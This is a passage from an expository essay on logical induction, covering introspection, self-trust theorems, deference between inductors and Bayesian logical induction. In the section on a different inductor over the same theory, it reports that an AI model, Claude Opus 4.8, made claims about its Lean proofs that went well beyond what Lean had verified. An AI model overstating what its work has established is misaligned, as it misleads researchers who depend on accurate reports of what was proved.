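Her expectation is an average of prices, so it always lies between 0 and 1. On day 4, if the thresholds 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have prices of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, her expectation is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. If she were certain that X is exactly 0.6, she would price the first three at 1 and the last at 0, and her expectation would be 0.75. It would be too high because the definition rounds X up to the next multiple of 1/n, an error that disappears as n grows.

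These expectations converge, as prices do, and come to obey the usual rules of expectation. If Γ proves that Z_n = X_n + Y_n for every n, her expectation of Z_n approaches the sum of her expectations of X_n and Y_n. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Her expectation of 1(φ_n) on day n approaches P_n(φ_n). Below, A ≈ B means that A − B goes to 0 as n grows, and every sequence of sentences or quantities is efficiently computable.

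### Introspection

Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n", where a program can write down the bounds a_n and b_n in polynomial time. Take any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that:

- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n
- if P_n(φ_n) is below a_n − δ_n or above b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

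Suppose a share of φ_n costs $0.80, but a share of "0.7 < P_n(φ_n) < 0.9" costs only $0.60. A trader has access to the first price, so it can safely buy the second share, which pays $1 once the deductive process has worked through the reasoner's program. If such errors kept occurring, the trader would exploit the prices.

The trader's order must vary continuously with the price of φ_n, so it must shrink to zero as that price approaches 0.7 or 0.9. This is why the theorem leaves a margin around each bound. The margin can be arbitrarily narrow, provided that a program can write down its width in time, but it cannot be zero.

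The theorem gives the reasoner accurate beliefs about patterns in her prices. But Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether, on a particular day, she will have learned how a claim about a particular sentence's price relates to the price itself.

### A sentence about its own price

Gödel's diagonal lemma is the standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves. For each n, it yields a sentence χ_n that Γ proves equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < 0.5". These are the sentences that made discontinuous traders unbeatable.

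Unlike the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", χ_n has a consistent truth value, because the program outputs a definite price on day n. Choosing that price is difficult because any price below 0.5 is too low and any other price is too high.

The continuous trader described earlier never loses on χ_n, because it buys only when the sentence is true and sells only when it is false. Whenever the price is outside 0.49 to 0.51, it places a full order and gains at least 51 cents. If this happened infinitely often, the trader would exploit the prices, so the price must eventually stay inside that range.

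The argument also works for a narrower range. On day n, a trader could increase its order from nothing to a full share over a price range of width 2^(−n), because a program can write that number down quickly. The price of χ_n is therefore within 2^(−n) of 0.5 for all large n.

By introspection, the price of "0.49 < P_n(χ_n) < 0.51" approaches 1. But "P_n(χ_n) < 0.5" is equivalent to χ_n, so its price is about 0.5. The reasoner knows that her price is very close to 0.5 but cannot tell which side it is on. She can find out after day n, once the deductive process has computed the day-n price precisely enough, and the price of χ_n then goes to 1 or 0.

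Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, if each sentence is true exactly when its own price is below p, the prices converge to p. For p = 0.8, the results on bias imply that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent. The price is usually just below 0.8 and sometimes at or just above it, and no efficient trader can profit from predicting which it will be.

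They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks someone to judge the claim "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent." If she is confident then that the claim is true, it will be false, and if she doubts it, it will be true. The best she can do is keep her probability so close to 80 per cent that she can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

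The reasoner's expectations of her current prices and expectations cause no trouble even here:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_n(φ_n)") and E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_n(X_n)").

For χ_n, both sides of the first formula are about 0.5. An average changes very little when a price moves slightly from one side of 0.5 to the other.

### Expected later prices

A Bayesian who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer is already convinced today. A logical inductor's prices also change through calculation, so this reasoning about evidence does not apply directly. A similar result nevertheless holds. Let f be a deferral function, and write m for the later day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove

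E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_m(X_n)"),

which they call expected future expectations, and

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_m(φ_n)"),

which they call no expected net update. These are approximate versions of the martingale condition, for quantities and for sentences. If the reasoner can work out that her later prices will follow some efficiently computable pattern, her present prices come to follow it too.

To see why, suppose that on infinitely many days φ_n costs 0.4 but the reasoner expects its price on day m to be 0.6. A trader can buy one share of φ_n now and sell the later price by selling 1/n of a share of each of the n threshold sentences "P_m(φ_n) > 0", "P_m(φ_n) > 1/n" and so on. Let q be the actual price of φ_n on day m.

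| | Day n | From day m |
|---|---|---|
| Buy φ_n, then sell it again | −$0.40 | +q |
| Sell the threshold sentences, then pay what they are worth | +$0.60 | −q, to within 1/n |
| Total | +$0.20 | 0, to within 1/n |

The trader gains about 20 cents whatever q is, and whether or not φ_n is true. Until the deductive process proves what q was, the trader's worst case is that φ_n is false and every threshold sentence is true, which would cost it 80 cents. It can wait for that proof before trading again, so its total risk stays bounded. If the discrepancy kept returning, a continuous version of this trader would exploit the prices.

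The trader has to recognise day m when it arrives, which is why f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n). The delay can be very long, for example 2ⁿ days.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the result without constructing this trader. They first use introspection to show that on day m, the reasoner's price for φ_n and her expectation of that price nearly agree. They then use preemptive learning, extended to expectations, which implies that if the difference between two quantities will reliably be near 0 on a later day, it is already near 0 on day n.

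### Trust in later prices

Expecting your later probabilities to match your current ones on average is not enough for trust, because your later self could still get every answer backwards. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) describe a reasoner who gives φ probability 0.5 and is sure that her later self will work out whether φ is true, then give it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false.

A stronger theorem rules this out. Let w_m be a weight between 0 and 1 whose formula may depend continuously on all the prices up to day m. Garrabrant and colleagues prove what they call no expected net update under conditionals:

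E_n("X_n × w_m") ≈ E_n("E_m(X_n) × w_m").

The trader argument needs only a small change. Suppose the left side is lower. On day n, a trader buys X_n × w_m and sells E_m(X_n) × w_m. By day m, w_m is known, so the trader's purchase is equivalent to w_m shares of X_n. Selling these at the current price, E_m(X_n), brings in exactly what it owes.

To see how this excludes the insane reaction, let X_n be 1(φ_n) and w_m be the later price. If that price were 0 whenever φ_n is true and 1 whenever φ_n is false, the left side would be 0 and the right side 0.5.

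Other weights give an approximate form of reflection. Let w_m be 1 if φ_n costs exactly 0.7 on day m, and let it fall steadily to 0 as the price moves to 0.69 or 0.71. Wherever this weight is above 0, the later price is within 0.01 of 0.7. Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives

E_n("1(φ_n) × w_m") / E_n("w_m") ≈ 0.7, to within 0.01,

provided that the expected weight stays above some positive number. So if the reasoner learned that her later price would be about 0.7, she would give φ_n about 0.7 too.

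The weight can also depend on the later prices of other sentences. For example, it could be high only when the price of "rain in the hills" is near 0.9. The reasoner therefore doesn't expect her later self to make the mistake of the forecaster in the earlier example, who ignored what the hill price showed about rain in the valley. The theorem thus approximates deference to the later self, using a few prices at a time.

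It also implies that the reasoner expects her later prices to be more accurate. Let Q be the price of φ_n on day m and let p be its price on day n. Taking Q itself as the weight gives E_n("1(φ_n) × Q") ≈ E_n("Q²"). Her expected Brier score for the later price is then

E_n("(Q − 1(φ_n))²") ≈ p − E_n("Q²"),

and her expected score for today's price is p − p². Lower scores are better, and the later price wins by E_n("Q²") − p². Since p ≈ E_n("Q"), this is roughly the variance of the later price. If φ_n costs 0.5 today and she thinks it will cost 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, she expects a score of 0.25 from today's price and 0.09 from the later one. If she expects the price to stay where it is, she expects no improvement.

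### The self-trust theorem

People have long wanted a formal system that can show its own reasoning to be trustworthy. In slides on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues trace this wish to David Hilbert in 1900. The natural version in logic is a theory that proves, for every φ, "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true". By proving this for a contradiction, the theory would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a theory with enough arithmetic can do that only if it is inconsistent.

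Probabilities allow a weaker kind of trust. As we have seen, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to expect no contradiction from its axioms within any computable number of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for stronger theories. If set theory is consistent, then for any computable function f, the reasoner becomes nearly certain on day n that set theory has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. If a program lists inconsistent theories in polynomial time, she becomes nearly certain by day n that the nth is inconsistent, however long the shortest proof of a contradiction is.

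These results concern deduction. To express trust in her probabilities, one would like to say that if the reasoner learned her later price for φ would be above p, she would give φ at least p today. The theorem called self-trust comes close to this. It uses a threshold function with a ramp of width δ:

- Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x is at most y
- Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ
- Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x is above y + δ.

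Write α_n for Ind_δ(P_m(φ_n) > p_n), where the width δ may depend on n. The theorem is

E_n("1(φ_n) × α_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("α_n"),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to 0. It follows from the weighted theorem with α_n as the weight. The left side is close to the expectation of P_m(φ_n) × α_n. This product is never less than p_n × α_n, since α_n is 0 unless the later price is above p_n.

Dividing by the expected weight gives an approximate form of simple trust. The reasoner may think φ_n unlikely today, but in the cases where she will later assign it a probability above 0.95, she expects it to be true at least 95 per cent of the time. Applying the theorem to not-φ_n gives the other half of simple trust. Replacing φ_n with a quantity X_n and using a ramp on her later expectation of X_n gives an approximate form of Dorst and colleagues' total trust.

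### Why the threshold needs a ramp

Let λ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day m will be below 0.5. Suppose a coherent reasoner satisfied exact reflection towards her later price on day n, so that

P(λ_n given P_m(λ_n) = q) = q

for every q she thinks possible. If q is below 0.5, the condition implies that λ_n is true, so the left side is 1. If q is 0.5 or more, the condition implies that λ_n is false, so the left side is 0. No value of q satisfies the equation, so exact reflection is inconsistent with coherence here.

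A sharp threshold fails for the same reason. Γ refutes "λ_n is true and P_m(λ_n) is at least 0.5" for every n, so the price of this claim goes to 0. But the price of "P_m(λ_n) is at least 0.5" goes to about 0.5, because the reasoner doesn't know which side of 0.5 her later price will be on. Self-trust with a sharp threshold at 0.5 would require the first price to be at least half the second, or about 0.25, apart from a shrinking error.

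A ramp avoids this problem. Like χ_n, λ_n is a sentence about the price on day m, so its price that day is within 2^(−m) of 0.5 once m is large. If the ramp starts at 0.5 and is 0.01 wide, α_n is almost 0 whichever side of 0.5 the price is on, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. If the ramp starts at 0.4, α_n is 1, and the theorem requires only that the reasoner give λ_n a probability of at least 0.4.

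Garrabrant and colleagues regard the sharp version as undesirable as well as false. Someone who learns her later self's exact price knows something that her later self could not use in setting it, and a good reasoner should use that knowledge. For λ_n, the exact price determines whether the sentence is true. If she learns that her later price is exactly 0.5, she should give λ_n almost no probability, but if she learns only that it is extremely close to 0.5, she should give λ_n a probability of about 0.5.

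The difference affects what she can delegate. Suppose she lets her later self decide whether to take an even $1 bet on λ_n, accepting if its price is at least 0.5. Her later self will then accept exactly when the bet loses. If the stake instead rises gradually from $0 at a price of 0.5 to $1 at 0.51, her later self will bet almost nothing, so she will lose almost nothing.

### Limits of self-trust

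The theorems hold only in the limit as n grows, so they do not determine how much the reasoner should trust her price list for day 1,000. One can apply them to a single sentence by repeating it every day, but the result that she expects no net update then implies little more than that the sentence's price converges.

They also depend on every later list of prices belonging to the same logical inductor. In the standard objections to reflection, someone expects a drug or forgetting to spoil her later opinions. The criterion allows prices to be spoiled in this way on finitely many days. If the prices were all 0 on day 23, nothing in the theorems would require the reasoner to have predicted this on day 22. But if a drug set every price to 0 on infinitely many days that a trader could recognise by the prices, the trader could keep buying theorems at price 0, and the prices would no longer form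 a logical inductor. Self-trust is safe in the long run because the criterion excludes such cases.

The self-trust theorem also leaves a gap in rare cases. It bounds an expected product, which we divide by the expected weight to get a conditional probability. Suppose the remaining error on day n is 0.01. If the expected weight is 0.5, the bound on the conditional probability is p − 0.02. If the expected weight is 0.02, the bound is only p − 0.5. When the expected weight goes to 0, the theorem may never give a useful bound, so the reasoner might not trust her later self in circumstances she thinks increasingly unlikely.

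A further limit concerns what else she assumes. It would be convenient to have

E_n("E_m(X_n)" given ψ) ≈ E_n(X_n given ψ)

for any sentence ψ. Someone making a plan might suppose that she will take a certain action, and then want to rely on her later estimate of how well it turns out. But this formula is false in general. Let ψ be "Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction", and suppose its price converges to 0.7. Let X_n be 1(ψ). Given ψ, her expectation of X_n is 1. But her later price for ψ will still be about 0.7, and assuming ψ does not change the result of that calculation. Given ψ, she therefore expects her later self to give ψ 0.7.

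She isn't making a mistake, because she has assumed something that her later self will not have learned. The same can happen with a sentence that Γ does settle, if the answer comes after day m. For example, she may assume that a remote digit of π is a 7 and still expect to assign that claim probability 0.1 on day m.

Having only the later self assume ψ doesn't repair the formula. Suppose a calculation that finishes by day m will settle e, which has probability 0.5 today, and that ψ has probability 0.9 if e is true and 0.1 if it is false. Today, the probability of e given ψ is 0.9. On day m, it will be 1 or 0, depending on the calculation, and today's expectation of it is only 0.5. Both selves have to assume ψ:

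E_n("E_m(X_n given ψ)" given ψ) ≈ E_n(X_n given ψ).

In the example, the average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, as it should be. For any fixed ψ that Γ does not refute, this version follows from the result that conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added.

The original formula can also hold when the later self will know whether the assumption is true. Suppose the assumption φ_n changes with n, and a program can decide it in time polynomial in m. Provability induction then brings the price of φ_n on day m close to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. That price can serve as the weight w_m, which gives

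E_n("X_n × 1(φ_n)") ≈ E_n("E_m(X_n) × 1(φ_n)").

Dividing by P_n(φ_n) gives the conditional form, but only if P_n(φ_n) stays above some fixed positive number. If φ_n is the statement that the reasoner will take an action she is increasingly sure she won't take, this argument doesn't show that she can rely on her later estimate of the action's consequences.

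## Deference to a slower inductor

The self-trust results apply only when the later prices come from the reasoner's own program, but she often has to rely on somebody else who has thought for longer. Suppose that on day n she must price a sentence φ_n using a fast inductor P. A slower inductor Q spends more computation on each price and will eventually price φ_n at q_n. She has Q's source code, so she can write down and price claims such as "q_n is above 0.7", but she has no time to run the code. The prices of these claims give her an expectation of q_n, written E_n("q_n"). The question is when P_n(φ_n) must approach E_n("q_n").

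*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when one agent would leave another's decisions alone. It adopts what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, that a theory of trust must allow for a trusting agent who cannot predict what the trusted agent will do. Trust must then rest on more abstract facts about the trusted agent. For Q, the relevant fact is which traders cannot exploit its prices.

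### The same inductor on a later day

Earlier theorems cover the case in which q_n is the reasoner's own price for φ_n on a later day f(n), with f a deferral function. Her current price for φ_n approaches her expectation of q_n, and the self-trust theorem gives an approximate form of simple trust.

If she waits long enough, stronger traders also cannot exploit the later prices. Suppose we keep only the price lists for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and renumber them 1, 2, 3, 4, so that list n comes from day 2^(2^n). Suppose we also do the same with the deductive process. If no polynomial-time trader can exploit the original lists, no exponential-time trader can exploit the renumbered ones. A trader runs in exponential time if, for some constant c, it takes at most c × 2^(cn) steps on day n.

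To see why, suppose an exponential-time trader did exploit the renumbered lists. Another trader could copy it in the original market by placing orders only on days 4, 16, 256 and so on. Say the first trader takes 2^(10n) steps on its day n. On its sixth day it takes 2^60 steps, and the copy places the same order on day 2^64 of the original market. From then on, the step count is always smaller than the day number, so the copy runs in polynomial time. The copy makes the same gains and losses as the first trader, and its possible losses can't grow between its trading days because the deductive process only removes plausible worlds. The copy would therefore exploit the original prices, which is impossible.

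The function 2^(2^n) is a deferral function, so the self-trust theorem applies to it. On day n the reasoner trusts prices that no exponential-time trader can exploit, although her own prices need only be unexploitable by polynomial-time traders. The same proof works for any other computable limit on the traders' running time, if the selected days are far enough apart.

The slower inductor is stronger here because the extra time goes into running the same market for longer, with more traders and more theorems. A program that computes P's prices and then counts to a trillion before publishing them is slower than P but no better. Good prices on the selected days also don't imply good prices in general, since the prices on all the other days could be nonsense and never converge.

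### A different inductor over the same theory

Demski is currently studying when one inductor should trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for people who may want to work with him, describes a version of the problem in which one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI. The forum post *what comes with cheap math* describes his work on this with Anson Berns. They have been translating the results of Dorst and colleagues into logical induction to get a criterion of trustworthiness, and then checking whether particular constructions meet it.

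Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, did most of the mathematics and wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. At the time of the post, Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the exact statements they prove. His way of working had already exposed several big gaps between the model's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected more. He intended to publish a version he had written and checked himself, and the results are tentative until he does.

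In a forum comment, dranorter claims more confidently that a logical inductor can come to believe another inductor's probabilities if those probabilities are known to come from longer thought or have proved better in some other way. The comment gives no proof, and the proof for an inductor's own later prices does not directly apply to another inductor's.

Suppose φ_n costs 0.4 and the reasoner expects q_n to be 0.6. As in the earlier proof, a trader can buy φ_n and sell a claim on q_n. But the trader can't later sell φ_n for q_n, because that is the price in another reasoner's market. It has to hold the share until the deductive process proves or refutes φ_n.

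Let t_n again be the truth value of φ_n, 1 or 0. The trader's gain is then

0.6 − 0.4 + t_n − q_n.

Suppose the trader does this ten times and q_n is 0.6 each time. If six of the ten sentences are true, it gains $2. If only four are true, it breaks even, and the reasoner's price of 0.4 was right. So the trader's profit depends on whether Q overprices φ_n on the days when the trader bets. Even if Q is well calibrated over all days, the trader may not profit, because it chooses its days by looking at the reasoner's prices.

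Q can easily be biased on those days. Let φ_n be "the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is even", and suppose that no polynomial-time rule can predict these digits, so that Q's price q_n converges to 0.5. Now add to the reasoner's TradingFirm one extra trader that computes the digit, however long this takes. The reasoner's program P is still a logical inductor, since the firm still contains every polynomial-time trader, but its price now goes to 1 when the digit is even and to 0 when it is odd. The reasoner expects q_n to be about 0.5 and rightly ignores it. On days when P's price is near 0, Q's price is about 0.5 too high. If Q counted to an enormous number before answering, it would be the slower of the two but just as biased. So longer computation is not a sufficient reason to defer, even when both programs satisfy the logical induction criterion over the same theory.

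### When Q can simulate P

Q should do better if the traders in its market have time to run P's program. Any polynomial-time inductor over Γ provides such a Q if we read its prices late enough. Let g(n) be the number of steps that P's program takes to produce its prices for day n, and let q_n be the other inductor's price for φ_n on day g(n). A polynomial-time trader in that market can compute P_n(φ_n) by running P's program. If Q overpriced φ_n whenever P's price was low, this trader could sell φ_n on exactly those days.

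This suggests that the reasoner must defer to such a Q about sentences that Γ proves or refutes. The following argument is a sketch, not a published theorem.

1. Choose a schedule of days so far apart that, before each new one, the deductive process has settled the previous φ_n and finished computing the previous q_n.
2. On each scheduled day, a trader in the reasoner's market buys w_n shares of φ_n and sells w_n claims on q_n. The gap is E_n("q_n") − P_n(φ_n). The amount w_n is 0 if the gap is at most 0.1, rises steadily as the gap grows, and is 1 if the gap is 0.2 or more.
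3. The trader gains w_n × (gap + t_n − q_n) on each bet, apart from a small rounding error.
4. Traders in Q's market can compute w_n by running P's program. Answers arrive before the next scheduled day, so the theorem on unbiasedness from feedback applies, and Q's average bias under the weights w_n goes to 0.
5. The terms t_n − q_n therefore roughly cancel in the long run, and the trader gains at least about 10 cents per share. It has only one bet open at a time, so it never has more than a dollar at stake in unsettled bets.

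If the gap reached 0.2 infinitely often on scheduled days, this trader would exploit the reasoner's prices. The same argument works for a gap of any other fixed size, and a trader with the opposite orders deals with gaps in the other direction. So on scheduled days

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("q_n").

The schedule may contain very few days, since each one must wait for both a proof about φ_n and Q's full computation. The argument still rules out any regular disagreement. For example, if the gap were 0.2 on every tenth day, one could choose a schedule that uses only those days.

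Irregular disagreements are harder because the gap might be large infinitely often, but only on days that the schedule misses. The natural remedy is a trader that waits until its last bet has settled and then bets on the next large gap. But its orders must be continuous, so it makes a small bet when the gap is only slightly above 0.1, and it may make many small bets before any of them settles. The theorem on unbiasedness requires each answer to be known before the next selected day, so the main missing step is a version that allows overlapping bets.

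A backwards forecaster can satisfy the martingale condition, so that condition alone would be a weak form of deference. But the argument extends to weights that also depend on q_n. Let v_n be a weight like the one used earlier for the reasoner's own later price, above 0 only when q_n is within 0.01 of 0.7. A trader can compare her expectations of "1(φ_n) × v_n" and "q_n × v_n", and profit if they keep differing. Traders in Q's market can see Q's price and compute P's, so Q has to be unbiased on the days when q_n is close to 0.7. The reasoner therefore gives φ_n about 0.7 in the cases where q_n is close to 0.7, as long as she doesn't think these cases too improbable. Replacing v_n with a ramp gives a counterpart of the self-trust theorem.

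The reasoner doesn't have to know that Q is a logical inductor. The trader profits because Q's outputs are unbiased on the days the trader selects, and it would profit in the same way from any other program with that property. In this respect the argument supports a different version of dranorter's claim, in which the forecaster's record matters rather than how it was built.

Which inductor counts as slower depends on the days being compared. On a late enough day m, polynomial-time traders in the reasoner's market have time to run Q's program for day n, so her price on day m can reflect q_n. By the same argument, Q's price on day n would approach Q's expectation of her price on day m.

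This argument ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, a complication Demski mentions. Suppose φ_n says that a bank will fail, and depositors read Q's forecasts. A price near 1 might cause a run on the bank and a price near 0 might prevent one, so either forecast could prove accurate. The reasoner could then trust Q's probabilities and still wish Q had published different ones. But she would not trust Q as Demski and colleagues define trust in *Understanding Trust*, where one agent trusts another only if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

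### Independent sentences

For a sentence φ that is independent of Γ, the trader in the sketch never finds out whether its share pays. This leaves room for permanent disagreement. Given any logical inductor P over Γ, one can build another that converges to a different probability for φ. Choose a number r > 0 and define

R_n(ψ) = [r × P_n(ψ and φ) + P_n(ψ and not-φ)] / [r × P_n(φ) + P_n(not-φ)].

R's prices are the probabilities that P would assign after seeing evidence that is r times as likely if φ is true as if φ is false. If P's price for φ converges to 0.5 and r is 4, then R's price converges to 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. By choosing r, one can make this limit any number strictly between 0 and 1.

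R is a logical inductor over the same theory and the same deductive process, because any bet in R's market has a copy in P's. To copy the purchase of one share of ψ at R's price, a trader in P's market

- buys r shares of "ψ and φ" and one share of "ψ and not-φ"
- sells r × R_n(ψ) shares of φ and R_n(ψ) shares of not-φ.

By the definition of R, the sales bring in what the purchases cost. The copy gains or loses the same amount as the original bet if φ is false, and r times as much if φ is true. For example, a trader in R's market might buy one share of φ itself for 80 cents. The copy buys four shares of φ for $2.00 and sells 3.2 shares of φ and 0.8 shares of not-φ, also for $2.00. If φ is true, the copy gains 80 cents, four times the original trader's gain of 20 cents. If φ is false, both lose 80 cents.

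Multiplying gains and losses by a fixed number does not affect whether they are bounded. So if some efficiently computable trader exploited R, its copy would exploit P, which is impossible. The full proof also caps R's prices to keep them between 0 and 1 on days when P's prices are incoherent, and changes the copied orders slightly.

A reasoner who uses P can therefore know that R's price for φ is about 0.8 and keep her own at 0.5 forever. Suppose a trader buys a share of φ from her for 50 cents and sells her a claim on R's price for 80 cents. Once the deductive process has computed R's price, the trader owes her 80 cents. It is left with a share of φ that it bought for 50 cents and that the deductive process will never settle. If it repeats the trade every day, its possible losses grow without limit.

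More computation would not help. Reading R's prices only on days 2^(2^n), or on days even further apart, gives an inductor whose traders have time to run P's program, but its price for φ still converges to 0.8. The criterion allows the reasoner to adopt R's opinion about φ but does not require her to. For her to defer about such sentences, someone has to build deference into her program, as Eisenstat did for his Bayesian logical inductor.

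### The inductor's own limit

The reasoner's limit probability P_∞(φ) is what she would think of φ after unlimited time. One might expect her to trust it at least as much as her price on any particular later day. In a short forum post, Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has two properties for every sentence φ:

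1. Peano arithmetic proves that P_∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1.
2. P_n(φ) ≈ E_n("P_∞(φ)").

The first property is needed because an expectation makes sense only for a quantity the theory can prove exists. The second is the martingale condition with the limit as the forecaster. It does not follow from the result on expected later prices, because that result concerns the price on a definite day f(n), which is computable, and the limit is not computable.

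Even the first property takes some work to establish. Peano arithmetic can prove that the prices converge if Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, the deductive process would eventually rule out every world, and the usual proof of convergence would fail. Garrabrant considers a program with an extra instruction to set every price to 0 from then on if the deductive process ever turns out to be inconsistent. The program never carries out this instruction, assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the instruction lets Peano arithmetic prove that the limit exists, since the prices converge as usual if there is no contradiction and go to 0 if there is one.

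This program fails the second property. Let ⊤ be a trivial truth such as "φ or not-φ". Its price converges to 1, but Peano arithmetic can prove only that the limit, P_∞(⊤), is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The reasoner's expectation of P_∞(⊤) therefore converges to her limit probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is below 1. If that probability is 0.7, she is practically certain of ⊤ but expects her final probability for it to be 0.7.

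She has no such doubts about any later day she can specify. For every deferral function f, her expectation of the price of ⊤ on day f(n) goes to 1, because she comes to expect no contradiction by then. The remaining probability of 0.3 is for contradictions that would appear only after all such days. Traders can't correct her doubts about the limit, because Peano arithmetic proves that "P_∞(⊤) = 1" is equivalent to its own consistency, so the deductive process never settles a bet on it.

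A commenter on the post first tried a milder instruction, which freezes the prices when a contradiction appears. If there is a contradiction, the limit is the price on some later day. But no computable function provably reaches that day, so the result on expected later prices does not apply here.

The commenter then proposed changing the deductive process, along lines Garrabrant had suggested. If the process ever finds a contradiction, it stops listing theorems of Peano arithmetic. Instead it goes through the sentences in alphabetical order and keeps adding the first one that is logically consistent with its list so far. This switch never happens either, so the prices are unchanged. But Peano arithmetic can now prove that the process always describes some consistent theory, though it can't prove that the theory is Peano arithmetic. It can therefore prove that the prices converge and that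 the price of ⊤ converges to 1.

To get the second property for other sentences, it is enough to show that the reasoner becomes nearly certain of

"P_n(φ) is within ε of P_∞(φ)"

for every margin ε > 0. The commenter argued that Peano arithmetic proves the prices converge, so it must prove this sentence for all but finitely many n, and provability induction does the rest. This confuses two claims. Peano arithmetic proves that there is some day after which the price stays within ε of its limit. It need not prove, of any particular day, that this day is late enough. The commenter later marked the step as false and added that a modified proof for Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" suggested that the construction was broken.

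If there is a contradiction, the deductive process would fill its list with sentences chosen alphabetically, and the final price of φ would depend on this choice rather than on anything the reasoner knows today. Suppose the current price of φ is 0.6, and she gives probability 0.7 to there being no contradiction, in which case she expects a limit of 0.6. If she also thinks the alphabetical procedure would end up listing φ, her expected limit is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72.

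The comparison with later days shows how much depends on being able to finish a calculation. For a fixed sentence φ and any deferral function f, consider the claim "P_n(φ) is within ε of P_f(n)(φ)". Both prices approach the same limit, so the claim is true for every large n, and Peano arithmetic can prove each instance by computing the two prices. Provability induction then makes the reasoner nearly certain of it. She remains nearly certain even if she assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which gives

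E_n("P_f(n)(φ)" given that Peano arithmetic is consistent) ≈ P_n(φ).

The commenter had also proposed this formula, but the proof given there used the limit, which required the kind of step that had failed. Comparing the two finite days directly avoids that step. No calculation serves the same purpose for P_∞(φ), because the price could always change again after the last day checked.

Garrabrant also asked whether the self-trust theorem has a version for the limit, and whether some simple addition to the logical induction criterion would imply everything one could want of beliefs about P_∞. No one in the discussion under the post answers either question or produces an inductor with both of the properties he described.

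## Bayesian logical induction

A logical inductor defers to its own later prices only approximately and in the limit. Sam Eisenstat's modified inductor defers exactly, from the first day, because its definition requires it to. Eisenstat has not published the work himself, but Demski and colleagues describe it in an appendix to *Understanding Trust* and call it Bayesian logical induction.

Eisenstat starts with an ordinary logical inductor, Q, and uses it to build a second one, P. P copies Q's prices for every sentence that traders can realistically bet on. It also assigns probabilities to claims about what Q's entire price list will be tomorrow. Eisenstat chooses these probabilities so that moving from today's prices to tomorrow's amounts to conditioning on tomorrow's list.

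Q must be propositionally coherent every day. It must assign price 1 to any sentence that is true by its form alone, such as "φ or not-φ". If the form of φ and ψ shows that they can't both be true, the price of "φ or ψ" must be the sum of their prices. The algorithm described earlier doesn't do this, because MarketMaker assigns price 0 to every sentence that nobody trades in, including tautologies. Restricting MarketMaker's search to coherent lists fixes this. The fixed-point argument still works because a weighted average of coherent lists is coherent.

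### Small and large sentences

On any day, Q gives a considered price to only finitely many sentences. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, these are the ones that some trader in the firm buys or sells that day. Demski and colleagues call them small and all other sentences large. A large sentence may become small later, after more traders have joined.

Changing the prices of large sentences in any way doesn't break the logical induction criterion. Each efficiently computable trader joins the firm on some day, and every sentence it trades in after that is small. These price changes therefore affect its trades on only finitely many days, which can't turn bounded gains into unbounded ones. For this argument to work, the small sentences must also include any sentence whose price a trader uses without trading in it, since changing that price could change its trades.

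A sentence that states a complete price list is always large on the day it describes. If there are 2ⁿ small sentences on day n, then on day 100 writing down all their prices takes more than 10³⁰ symbols, while a trader that runs for n³ steps can write at most a million. Demski and colleagues therefore require the number of small sentences to grow faster than any polynomial. Eisenstat can then choose the probabilities of these price-list sentences freely, because no efficient trader can keep betting on them.

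### The four constraints

Let L be a written-out price list, and let L(φ) be the price of φ in L. "Q_m = L" is the claim that Q's price list for day m, after rounding, is L. Eisenstat requires the following.

1. If φ is small on day n, then P_n(φ) is Q_n(φ), rounded.
2. P_n(φ given Q_m = L) = L(φ) for every later day m.
3. If the condition mentions lists for several later days, the latest one determines the probability. For example, P_n(φ given Q_m = L and Q_k = K) = L(φ) if m is later than k.
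4. The probabilities of tomorrow's possible lists balance today's prices: P_n(φ) = Σ P_n(Q_(n+1) = L) × L(φ), where the sum runs over every list L that is possible after rounding.

The rounding in the first constraint leaves only finitely many possible lists for each day. The rounding has to preserve coherence, so one can't round each price separately. For example, if exactly one of three claims is true and each costs 1/3, rounding each to the nearest tenth would give a total of 0.9 instead of 1. The rounding must also become finer quickly. If a price stayed a cent too low forever, a trader could gain a cent a day from the rounding alone.

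The second constraint is deference, with Q's later list as the forecaster. The third applies when the reasoner considers two of Q's lists at once, and it assumes that the later list keeps everything of value in the earlier one. It also keeps the second constraint in force after an update, so once the reasoner has conditioned on tomorrow's list, she still defers to the list for the day after.

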